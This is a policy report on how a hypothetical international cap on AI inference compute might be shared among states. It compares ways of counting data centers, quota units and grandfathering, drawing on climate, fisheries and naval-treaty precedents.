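# Dividing a Global Cap on AI Inference Among States

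## What would a cap on AI inference limit, and why divide it among states?

A cap on AI inference would be an internationally agreed limit on the computing power used worldwide to run AI models. No such cap is in force. States that wanted one would have to choose a total and then decide how much of it each could use. Dividing the total is a hard problem, and debate over how to do it has barely begun. Similar problems arise in climate policy, where governments have argued for decades over how much each may emit, and in fisheries, where neighboring states divide a permitted catch.

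### Training, inference and serving compute

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. In training, a developer processes enormous amounts of text and other data on specialized chips and adjusts the parameters until the model's output improves. Inference is running the trained model. Each time someone asks a question, chips use the parameters to compute an answer, or a series of actions if the model operates software as an agent. Serving compute is the computing power used for inference.

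A developer trains a model over weeks or months, but inference continues for as long as people use the model and grows with the number of users. A common rule of thumb is that inference takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a short word or a piece of a longer one), so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token. If training took 10²⁴ operations, inference would use as many after five trillion tokens. A billion users would reach that total at 5,000 tokens each, roughly the length of a long magazine article.

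Specialists count these operations in FLOP (floating-point operations), and a limit on training caps the FLOP used in one run. Inference has no end point at which to count, so a cap has to apply to a rate, or to a total over some period such as a year. A convenient unit is the H100-equivalent, which measures a mixed stock of chips by the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used data-center chip) that would match its combined performance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. A cap might then be set at some number of million H100-equivalents of serving compute in a given year. A permit would be the right to use one unit for a set time, and a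 state's share is the percentage of the cap that it may use.

Compute is a rough measure of inference. Memory speed often limits inference more than arithmetic speed does. Better software gets more answers out of the same chip, so a fixed cap on compute would still let the amount of AI work grow.

Training and inference are also harder to separate than the definitions suggest. The same chips can do both. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, and its developer uses their scores to adjust the model's parameters. Scher and colleagues class this as training. An operator facing a cap on inference but no limit on training would have a reason to label inference as training. A cap would therefore need a companion rule on training, or inspectors who can tell the workloads apart.

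The case for limiting inference begins with the fact that limits on training alone don't account for what happens to a model afterward. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes three ways in which a model's abilities now depend on what happens after training. Users can let it reason for longer or try many times. Developers can add software that gives it tools and a memory. Engineers can compress strong models until they fit on consumer hardware. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ if the model can make repeated attempts.

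A cap on total inference would limit how much AI is used worldwide, including how many AI agents can work at once. It would not make any particular use safe, since a dangerous model might need only a tiny fraction of the world's chips. It would also affect far more people than a limit on training runs, which restricts a handful of developers. If the cap were binding, it would ration AI use by hospitals, software firms and schoolchildren.

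### What existing proposals limit

So far, laws on AI compute apply to training. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Ansari finds no obligation on inference in either of these or in the United Kingdom's emerging, non-statutory code.

Scher and colleagues go much further on training. They would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, under a council on which the United States and China each hold a veto. Data centers could keep serving existing models. They write that limits on inference "would require more invasive measures" and would become necessary if somebody had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run.

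Parts of their draft would affect serving compute indirectly. Every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection, and the council could limit the world's annual production of AI chips. As old chips wore out, a production limit would gradually act much like a cap on all AI computing. But the article on production has no rule for allocating the chips. Sales between member states carry a presumption of approval, so the chips would presumably go to whoever could pay.

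The phrase "global compute cap" comes from an older proposal, where it means a limit on the compute used to develop each AI system, not on total inference. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have states prohibit the development and use of any AI system whose development took more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Subject to safeguards, a state could still run any number of copies of a system just below that limit.

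*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) comes closer to limiting inference itself. Its example ceilings are 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a model. About 100,000 H100s running at their rated speed would reach the second ceiling. But this ceiling, too, appears to apply to each system separately. If so, twenty systems at the ceiling could use two million H100s.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. They list one further speed limit, 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, from a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues. Two of the eight proposals include caps on chip production, and five include reporting of compute use, which any cap on inference would need. None of the measures listed is a national share. Newer work on how such agreements might end also focuses on training. In *International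 Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when states should relax a limit on training compute.

We found no published proposal for national inference quotas, though one may exist, so most arguments about how to divide a cap have to come from other fields. Even the simpler schemes are still some way from adoption. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international compute proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and finds that they depend on tools, such as on-chip metering, that do not yet work well enough for this purpose.

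### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are discussing AI risk but, as far as is publicly known, not amounts of compute. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the Global Dialogue on AI Governance that the United Nations held in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. The talks between the United States and China matter more for a cap, because one that excluded either country would miss much of the inference it was meant to limit.

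Presidents Trump and Xi held three summits in 2026. The first, in Beijing in May, produced no signed text on AI, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that at the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. The two governments nonetheless announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official versions, which differ mainly in that the White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

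The Shenzhen summit of November 19 added little that anyone could measure. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without going into what the word means. Disputes over AI chips and export controls stayed open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

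None of these reported commitments contains a number. A cap on inference would take at least two more steps, because the two governments would have to accept some kind of quantitative limit on AI and then accept one on its everyday use.

### Why a global total needs a division

A limit on training runs can be the same for every state. If no run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, each government knows what to forbid on its own territory and can comply without knowing what other governments allow. Under a cap on the world's total inference, a government can't tell how much to allow unless the total is divided among states. For example, if the cap were 10 million H100-equivalents and one state planned to use six million, another five million and the rest of the world four million, together they would exceed the cap by 50%. No single state would have broken a rule, because none had a limit of its own.

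States also have to do most of the enforcement. Scher and colleagues make each party responsible for the chips within its jurisdiction, and expect domestic authorities to find the smaller data centers. Outsiders can't easily find these, since satellites can reliably detect only facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Small sites are a particular problem for a cap on inference because separate requests can run on separate machines. A hundred hidden sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents could answer about as many requests as one site of 100,000.

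States' consent matters a great deal because a cap would be hard to enforce. Ansari rated twenty technical mechanisms for governing inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state that deploys AI itself and wants to evade the rules. Finke assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, and expects states to comply mainly to protect their reputations. A state that thought its share was unfair would have a motive to cheat and a reasonable chance of getting away with it.

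In principle, states could cap inference without setting national shares. An international agency could auction permits to companies, or issue them in order of application until they ran out. But an auction favors the buyers with the most money, and a queue favors those whose data centers are ready. Governments that disliked the resulting distribution would soon reopen the question of national shares.

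The stakes are partly financial. A binding cap makes compute scarce, which raises its price above the cost of chips and power. Suppose an hour on one H100-equivalent costs $2 to supply and users under the cap will pay $5 for it. The extra $3 is a scarcity rent that goes to whoever holds the permit, so how the cap is divided determines who collects it.

The size of the cap and its division among states are separate questions. A state's allowance is its share multiplied by the cap. Because the shares add up to 100%, one state can get a larger share only if another gets a smaller one, whereas raising the cap gives every state more. The right size depends on how dangerous or disruptive large-scale AI use is, while the right shares depend on fairness and bargaining power.

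States would probably negotiate the size of the cap and its division together. A state with 40% of a cap of 10 million units can use four million. If the others insist on cutting its share to 30%, it can keep its four million only if the cap rises to about 13.3 million. Negotiators who can't agree on shares will be tempted to raise the cap, which would undermine its purpose.

There are four natural candidates for the rule that sets the shares. Grandfathering gives each state a share in proportion to its use or capacity in a past base year. The equal per capita rule sets shares in proportion to population. The GDP-weighted rule sets them in proportion to economic output, so a state with a tenth of the world's output may use a tenth of the cap. A need-based rule gives more to states whose people lack what AI services could provide, such as medical advice or teaching.

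Incumbents, fast-growing economies and the Global South would judge these rules differently. Incumbents are the states that already host or control much AI compute, above all the United States and China. Fast-growing economies care about which year's figures a rule uses, because a share that meets their needs today may be too small in ten years. The Global South here means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, with China counted separately. These groups overlap. India, for example, is a fast-growing economy in the Global South, so it could gain from a rule based on population but lose from one that permanently uses a single year's figures.

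## Where is AI served now, and to which state does a data center count?

Any rule for dividing a cap needs a count of each state's compute, either to set the shares or to check that states keep to them. The best public estimates come largely from the research organization Epoch AI. States could still dispute the amounts, and which state should answer for a data center when its site, owner and users are in different countries.

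### Where the chips are

About 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These estimates rest mainly on customs records. Factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so researchers can follow the chips from there to the countries that import them. The American lead is growing. 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026.

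An older method is to list known clusters, which are groups of chips that work together as one machine, and add up their performance by country. Using this method, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the list, found that Britain, Germany and Japan, which have long been strong in conventional supercomputing, now play marginal roles. The list includes only those Chinese systems that researchers could verify, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds.

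The two methods agree on the United States but give China 10% and 15%. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the customs figures include the surge in American purchases after May 2025. A list of known clusters also misses sites outside China. A negotiator should probably treat China's share as uncertain by several percentage points, or one or two million H100-equivalents under a cap of 40 million.

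Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about where chips are. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Trade records suggest that one route runs through Malaysia. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia across 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. A count based on Malaysian records would place some of those servers in the wrong country.

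The world's total AI compute is also growing fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put it at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The more recent *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 very large data centers, some still under construction in July 2026, amount to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the compute deployed worldwide. That implies a total of roughly 44 million. Growth probably explains most of the difference, because Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace continued, a census taken at the start of a two-year negotiation would cover only about 15% of the compute in place at the end.

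None of these figures separates inference from training. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers, so their training runs can't account for most of it. But nobody has published a reliable split between inference and training by country, so shares of total AI compute have to stand in for shares of inference compute. If American developers do most of their training at home, the US share of the world's inference is somewhat below 72%.

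### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The total for US owners must be higher, because other American firms own chips too. Chinese companies held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, including them would raise the Chinese share to between 7% and 8%.

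These numbers are also incomplete, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of the world's compute to "Other" customers whom the researchers could not place. Some owners try to stay obscure. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

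The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that run models on them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Their customers may live anywhere, and chip data can show which developer rents a machine but not where the users are. Companies have billing records and server logs that would help, but few reasons to publish them by country. The distribution of use, which matters most for fairness, is therefore harder to document than the location or ownership of chips.

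### One data center, three answers

A government's power over a facility depends on how the facility is linked to its state. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes the state where a company has its headquarters from the state where the work takes place. Swiss companies hold nine of the AI supply chain positions it records, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. The report adds that neither link is enough to show that a government has control.

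Consider a data center in Malaysia with 100,000 H100-equivalents, all running inference, whose owner is an American company. Suppose that 70% of its work is for users in India, 20% for users in Malaysia and 10% for users in Indonesia. There are at least three ways to charge this work to national quotas:

- By location, Malaysia uses all 100,000 units.
- By owner, the United States uses all 100,000.
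- By user, India uses 70,000, Malaysia 20,000 and Indonesia 10,000.

The choice could decide whether the center can operate. Malaysia has about 0.4% of the world's population. With the same share of a 40 million unit cap, it would be allowed about 170,000 units, and this one center would use more than half of them, mostly to serve foreigners. India's allowance, also based on population, would be about 7 million units, and its users' 70,000 would be 1% of that.

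Counting by location is the easiest rule to enforce. Malaysian inspectors can enter the building, and the Malaysian government can cut off its power. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty counts this way. But hosting then becomes a way to acquire or use up a quota. Gulf states already offer energy and capital to attract AI developers (Carnegie Endowment 2026). If a state's share depended on how much compute it hosted, these states would have another reason to attract compute before the counting began.

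Counting a data center by its owner makes the state with authority over the company responsible for it. The United States can order an American cloud provider to report on its foreign sites, even where the local government lacks the staff to inspect them. But ownership is easy to change. The company could sell the building to a local partner and rent it back, or keep the building and sell the chips. The United States' count would then fall, though the same company still ran the same machines. A treaty would need to specify whether "owner" means the owner of the building, the owner of the chips or the company that rents them, and provide a way to trace ownership through shell companies.

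Counting by user comes closest to measuring who benefits, but it is also the hardest method to keep records for. Someone in India can appear to be in Indonesia by routing a connection through a server there. A multinational company may send requests from an office in Singapore on behalf of staff in ten countries. An AI agent may work for hours without any human sending a request. Inspectors would need access to customer data to check the figures, and many governments and companies would resist giving it.

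States would also have to use the same method throughout. If the United States assigned the center to its host and Malaysia assigned it to its owner, neither would count it, and the world total would be 100,000 units too low. If they swapped methods, both would count it. Using one method to set shares and another to check compliance would be almost as harmful. If the treaty set each state's share by what its companies owned but charged each center to its host, the United States would receive an allowance for the Malaysian center, and Malaysia would have to count it against its own allowance.

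### What carbon accounting suggests

Climate policy has dealt with a similar problem. Under the United Nations climate convention, each government reports the emissions released on its territory, which is called production-based accounting. If a Chinese mill makes steel for a car that a French family buys, the mill's emissions count to China under this method and to France under consumption-based accounting. Researchers estimate a state's consumption-based emissions by taking its territorial emissions, subtracting those from producing its exports and adding those from producing its imports.

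The same sum works for inference:

compute used by residents = compute on the territory − compute serving foreign users + foreign compute serving residents

In the example, Malaysia hosts 100,000 units and uses 80,000 of them to serve foreigners. If Malaysians also used 5,000 units in Singapore, Malaysia's consumption would be 25,000 units. Both methods give the same world total if everyone applies them consistently, but they divide it differently among states.

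Consumption-based accounting assigns more emissions to rich countries that import goods and fewer to countries that export them. The pattern could be different for inference, because the United States is rich but probably exports a great deal of AI service. Its companies serve customers worldwide, and most of the chips are on its soil. Counting inference by the user's location would therefore lower its measured use and raise that of states with many users and few data centers. A poor state might welcome this if shares were based on past use, since its own past use would look larger. It might object if shares were based on population, because every query its people sent to a foreign data center would count against its allowance.

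Governments chose to count emissions by territory partly because they can control what happens there and estimate it from fuel records, whereas consumption figures depend on models of trade. AI use is easier to trace than the emissions from a ton of steel, because a provider can log each request and the machine time it took. But AI work is also much easier to move. A steel company needs years to build a mill abroad, while a cloud company can send a request to another country in a fraction of a second, so differences between national quotas would almost immediately affect where AI work is done.

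Combining the two may be most practical. The host would be responsible for keeping each center within its permits, since it can inspect the site. The provider would report how much inference it served to each country, and the host could ask those countries' governments to supply permits for their share. Small hosts such as Malaysia or Singapore could then keep serving their region without using up their own allowance, though they would depend on reports that are hard to check.

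### Remote access and the limits of location

American export controls mainly restrict where AI chips can go, not who can use them remotely. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, on the country caps on chips that the United States announced in 2025, the compute-policy researcher Lennart Heim pointed out that people can use AI chips from a distance. A company that can't import chips into China can rent time on chips in Malaysia. As of April 2026, US rules generally permitted this, and Epoch AI left Chinese use of foreign cloud services out of its smuggling estimates. China therefore has access to more compute than the chips on its territory provide, but how much more is unknown.

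The United States has since moved to close the gap. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, exporters need licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The license requirement now depends partly on who uses the chips, regardless of where the chips are located.

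A cap on inference would face a milder version of this problem. If China reached its limit and rented a million units in Malaysia, Malaysia would still need a million permits to cover them. The world total would stay the same, but China would have more than its share and the people of Malaysia less. Some governments might accept the rent as fair compensation. Such deals would threaten the cap itself if the host were outside the agreement, because no quota would cover the work. The members would then need a rule much like the American one, counting what a state's companies use in non-member countries against that state's quota.

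### What should a quota count?

The number of data centers in a country is a poor measure of its computing capacity. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but they range from a few racks to enormous campuses. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

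Chips are easy to count, but the count is misleading because chips differ in computing power. According to figures 何 reported, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of its compute, because it relies more on weaker chips. Broadcom, which produces Google's custom chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI, they had the computing power of 2 million H100s. A quota of 800,000 chips would therefore give a state that bought these chips two and a half times as much computing power as a state that bought H100s.

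The H100-equivalent corrects for this by measuring arithmetic speed, but a chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it works with, and lower precision is faster. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses the speed at 16 bits. Epoch AI uses the maximum speed at 8 bits, where an H100 is twice as fast, and uses the 16-bit figure for chips that can't work at 8 bits. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but has no 8-bit mode would therefore count as one H100-equivalent under the treaty and about half of one in Epoch AI's data. A state with many such chips would prefer Epoch AI's definition when inspectors counted its use, and the treaty's definition if past capacity determined its share.

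A cap on installed chips also doesn't account for how long they run. The Malaysian center could supply 2.4 million H100-equivalent-hours a day if its chips ran constantly, or 1.2 million if they sat idle half the time. Counting chip-hours would be fairer to a state whose chips sit idle while its users sleep, but inspectors would need meters they could trust. Counting the operations chips perform would require even finer metering.

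Tokens are the unit closest to what users receive, but a limit on tokens would encourage states to use the largest models they could run, because a token from a model with a trillion parameters takes about a hundred times as many operations as one from a model with 10 billion. Developers could also report fewer tokens for the same work by changing how their software divides text.

Under a quota measured in operations or H100-equivalents, a state with better technology gets more AI out of the same allowance. Memory speed is one reason, because a chip has to keep reading the model's parameters from memory as it produces text. Three chips that each had a third of the H100's arithmetic speed but the same memory speed would use up one H100-equivalent of quota, yet together they could read from memory three times as fast as an H100. For some kinds of inference, they would be a much better use of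 the quota.

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore did about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Suppose two states each had a fixed quota of a million H100-equivalents, and only one replaced its chips at the world average pace. After a year, that state could do about 80% more agent work than the other while both stayed within their quotas.

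Software widens the gap further. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports a test on a server with Nvidia's B200 chips in which a different program for running the model produced up to 500 tokens a second for a single user, about three times the usual speed. That test measured speed for one user, but a chip's total output is highest when it handles many requests together, because it can share work among them, according to Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO*. A data center needs a steady stream of users to do this. A small national center built to keep a country independent of foreign providers may not have one, so it could get fewer answers from each permit even with identical chips.

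A treaty could use an inference index instead of the H100-equivalent, but its members would have to agree on how to weight memory, arithmetic and connections, and the best weights depend on the model and the task. Each government would know which chips its own companies held and would favor weights that lowered the measured use of those chips. H100-equivalent-hours are cruder but simpler to verify. If the treaty used them, its members would need to revise the conversion rates every year or two, and states with old chips would still get less from their permits.

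### Seven groups of states

The table below gives one set of starting figures for comparing formulas, with compute counted by location. "Gulf states" means the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The population and output figures are approximate shares for 2025, with output at market exchange rates.

The compute figures for the United States and China are Epoch AI's estimates of where compute has gone since 2022. The European figure is much rougher. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, based on sites that companies or governments have made public, estimates that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centers by the end of 2026. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, that is 2 million H100-equivalents, or 3% to 4% of a world stock that might be 50 to 65 million by then. Some of this capacity is in Norway and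 Britain, which are outside the European Union, so the table lists 3% for the Union.

The compute figures for India, the Gulf states and sub-Saharan Africa are assumptions for the worked examples, and the true values could be half or double those shown. The last row covers the rest of the world, including Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada, Malaysia and Singapore, so its compute is very unevenly spread. If the table counted compute by owner, the American figure would probably be higher and the Chinese figure lower.

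| Group | Population (% of world, approx.) | Economic output (% of world, approx.) | AI compute by location (% of world, est.) | Basis for compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2 | 26.1 | 72 | Epoch AI estimate |
| China | 17.2 | 16.6 | 10 | Epoch AI estimate |
| European Union | 5.5 | 18.0 | 3 | Rough calculation from power capacity |
| India | 17.8 | 3.5 | 2 | Assumption |
| Gulf states | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2 | Assumption |
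| Sub-Saharan Africa | 15.5 | 1.7 | 0.2 | Assumption |
| Rest of the world | 39.1 | 32.1 | 10.8 | Remainder |

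## What if each state keeps its present share?

The simplest way to divide a cap is to let every state keep the share it already has. This is grandfathering, and it takes one formula:

state's share = state's compute in the base year ÷ world's compute in the base year

With 2026 as the base year and compute counted by location, the shares are the compute figures in the table of seven groups. The table below shows the resulting allowances under a cap of 40 million H100-equivalents, assuming a world population of 8.2 billion.

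| Group | Share of cap (%) | Allowance (H100-equivalents) | Allowance per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 28.8 million | 84 |
| China | 10 | 4 million | 2.8 |
| European Union | 3 | 1.2 million | 2.7 |
| India | 2 | 800,000 | 0.5 |
| Gulf states | 2 | 800,000 | 14 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.2 | 80,000 | 0.06 |
| Rest of the world | 10.8 | 4.3 million | 1.3 |

If the world now has about 44 million H100-equivalents, a cap of 40 million would cut every state's use by about 9%. Equal percentage cuts are attractive in a negotiation because no government has to switch off a larger fraction of its chips than any other, and officials need only one census to work out the shares.

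Equal cuts also preserve unequal starting points. The United States would get about 150 times as much compute per person as India. The table's figure for India is an assumption, but the gap would still be about 75-fold if the true figure were double that, and 300-fold if it were half. *Comment on cascading biases against poorer countries* (Kartha, Athanasiou and colleagues, 2018) objected to much smaller gaps in climate policy, where grandfathering emissions would give the United States nine times as much per person as India, and the European Union four times as much.

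### The choice of base year

When compute is growing quickly, a state's share depends heavily on the base date. The Federal Reserve (2026), in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, added up the capacity of known AI clusters month by month. Those figures give the following shares for five possible base dates.

| Base date | United States (%) | China (%) | European Union (%) | Rest of the world (%) |
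|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 40 | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| December 2022 | 49 | 30 | 11 | 11 |
| December 2023 | 66 | 14 | 6 | 13 |
| December 2024 | 62 | 23 | 3 | 11 |
| July 2025 | 69 | 18 | 4 | 10 |

Moving the base date from December 2023 to December 2024 would raise China's share by nine percentage points, or 3.6 million units under a cap of 40 million. The European Union tripled its known capacity between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, yet its share fell by two-thirds because the rest of the world built much faster. These data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity and miss many Chinese systems, so the exact shares are unreliable. Swings this large would still give every government a reason to push for the base year that favors it.

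An average over several years would help somewhat, but negotiators would have to decide what to average. If they added up each state's compute on the three December dates and divided by the world total, 2024 would account for almost three-quarters of that total, because the stock was much larger by then. The European Union would get 5% by this method, but 7% if they averaged its three yearly shares instead.

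Announcing a future base year would let states raise their shares by building before the census. Suppose the world has 44 million units on the base date and the cap is 40 million. A small state then gains about 0.9 permits for every extra unit it installs. In the earlier example, a unit cost $2 an hour to supply and a permit carried a scarcity rent of $3 an hour. At those prices, 0.9 permits would bring in $2.70 an hour, so the extra unit would pay for itself even if nobody used it. The permits would also keep their value after the unit wore out.

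If every state expanded by the same proportion before the census, none would gain a larger share. If they all expanded by half, the world would have 66 million units and a cap of 40 million, so operators would have to idle 39% of their chips instead of 9%. This would increase pressure to raise the cap. Counting only chips in use wouldn't solve the problem, since operators could run pointless work until the inspectors had finished.

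A base date in the past prevents a rush to add capacity, if nobody anticipated the date. Governments used one in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that measured most countries' targets against their 1990 emissions. Emissions change slowly enough for a seven-year-old figure to be a reasonable guide, but AI compute changes much faster. A treaty signed in 2027 with the same lag would use 2020. At the start of that year, known clusters in China had slightly more capacity than those in the United States, and by the end of it, the world's known capacity was still less than 2% of its July 2025 level.

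The most workable baseline date is probably one shortly before the talks become public. Negotiators would then have to decide how to treat chips that companies had ordered but not yet installed. States would also have an incentive to misreport their compute in the census, overstating it when officials are setting the shares and understating it when they are checking compliance.

### How the rule has worked elsewhere

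Fishing quotas are a close parallel, since governments set a total catch and then divide it. The European Union's system, which dates from 1983, sets each country's share mainly by what its fleet caught between 1973 and 1978, though ministers also adjusted the shares for communities that depended heavily on fishing. The system has prevented serious disputes among most members for four decades, but it proved very hard to change. British fishers complained for years that the old catch figures gave them too little of the fish in their own waters, and the issue became prominent in Britain's departure from the Union.

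The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 applied a similar idea to battleships, limiting the tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller allowances for France and Italy. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had proposed existing strength as the basis. Ships are easy to count, but the parties still disagreed about which ones counted as existing. Japan had just finished the battleship *Mutsu*, which the American plan listed as incomplete and due for scrapping. Japan insisted on keeping it, and in exchange the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. A dispute over half-built data centers could easily end the same way, with each side getting an exception and the total rising as a result.

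The Washington Naval Treaty ended a costly race in battleships, but the competition partly moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%, and many of its naval officers resented the ratio. In 1934 Japan demanded equality and then gave notice that it would leave. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan's militarism and its war aims in China also contributed greatly to its withdrawal, but the ratio gave the treaty's opponents a simple grievance, and the treaty had no procedure for adjusting to a rising power.

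Kyoto is a less demanding test, since it gave targets only to developed countries. *Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement* (Dooley, Holz and colleagues, 2021) describes it as grandfathering because those countries accepted entitlements in proportion to their current emissions. The targets ranged from an 8% cut for the European Union to a 10% increase for Iceland. Some countries whose economies had shrunk after communism could choose an earlier base year, and the 1990 baseline left several of them with permits they didn't need.

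Poorer countries' reaction to a 2009 climate proposal suggests how they would receive a grandfathered cap on AI. At the Copenhagen climate conference that year, a newspaper published a draft that Denmark had prepared with other rich countries. According to Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, developing countries calculated that the draft would leave rich countries emitting about twice as much per person as developing countries in 2050. The leak caused an outcry, even though 2050 was four decades away.

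Companies can profit when governments give them free permits, as power companies did in the European Union's carbon market. In the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, governments had to give away at least 95% of permits, and they based most allocations on past emissions. Power companies still raised their prices to include the value of the permits, because burning coal used up permits they could otherwise have sold. They made large windfall profits, and since 2013 most power companies have had to buy their permits.

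Cloud providers would behave the same way. Users in the earlier example would pay $5 an hour whether or not the provider got its permit free. For the 28.8 million American permits, the scarcity rent of $3 an hour would come to about $750 billion a year. A treaty that grandfathers states' shares doesn't oblige states to grandfather companies too. The US government could auction its permits and keep the money, though its companies would lobby hard against this.

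### Is past use a reason to get more?

Most philosophers who have written about grandfathering emissions reject it. Simon Caney, one of its leading critics, has called it perverse. *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics* (Kamminga, 2020) quotes his two main objections, which are that grandfathering ignores need and would keep poor countries poor, and that it rewards the people who caused the problem.

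Bovens defends a limited version with the philosopher John Locke's argument about land. Settlers may fence off unused common land if they leave "enough and as good" for others and take no more than they can use. Some take large plots, some small ones and some none. Eventually further fencing would harm people, so the community stops it. Few would then demand that everyone get an equal plot, because the existing farmers acquired theirs fairly and have put work into them. Bovens argues that early industrial countries used the atmosphere in the same way while there was plenty of room for emissions, and that this gives them some claim to continue.

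Bovens then limits the claim severely. A boating club on a crowded lake can reasonably license the boats already there, because people who miss out can find another hobby, but countries without emission rights would miss out on industrialization. When continued ownership does others that much harm, the owner's claim weakens, much as the owner of the last working well in a desert may not charge whatever thirsty people will pay. Bovens says it would be "bordering on moral madness" to fix American and Indian emissions per person forever at a ratio such as 100 to 1. For AI compute, the table's figures imply a ratio of 150 to 1. So even the best-known philosophical defender of grandfathering would presumably reject making such a division permanent.

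Another defense depends on how hard it is to adjust. Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, imagines two equally rich people who emit 10 and 5 tons and must together come down to 10. Under an equal split, the first person would have to cut 5 tons and the second nothing. Allowing them 6 and 4 tons would spread the burden better. Knight applies this to Australia and Germany, which were about equally rich although Australia emitted twice as much per person. A limit of 6 tons per person would mean a 67% cut for Australians and a 33% cut for Germans. Limits of 8 and 4 tons would mean cuts of 56% and 44%.

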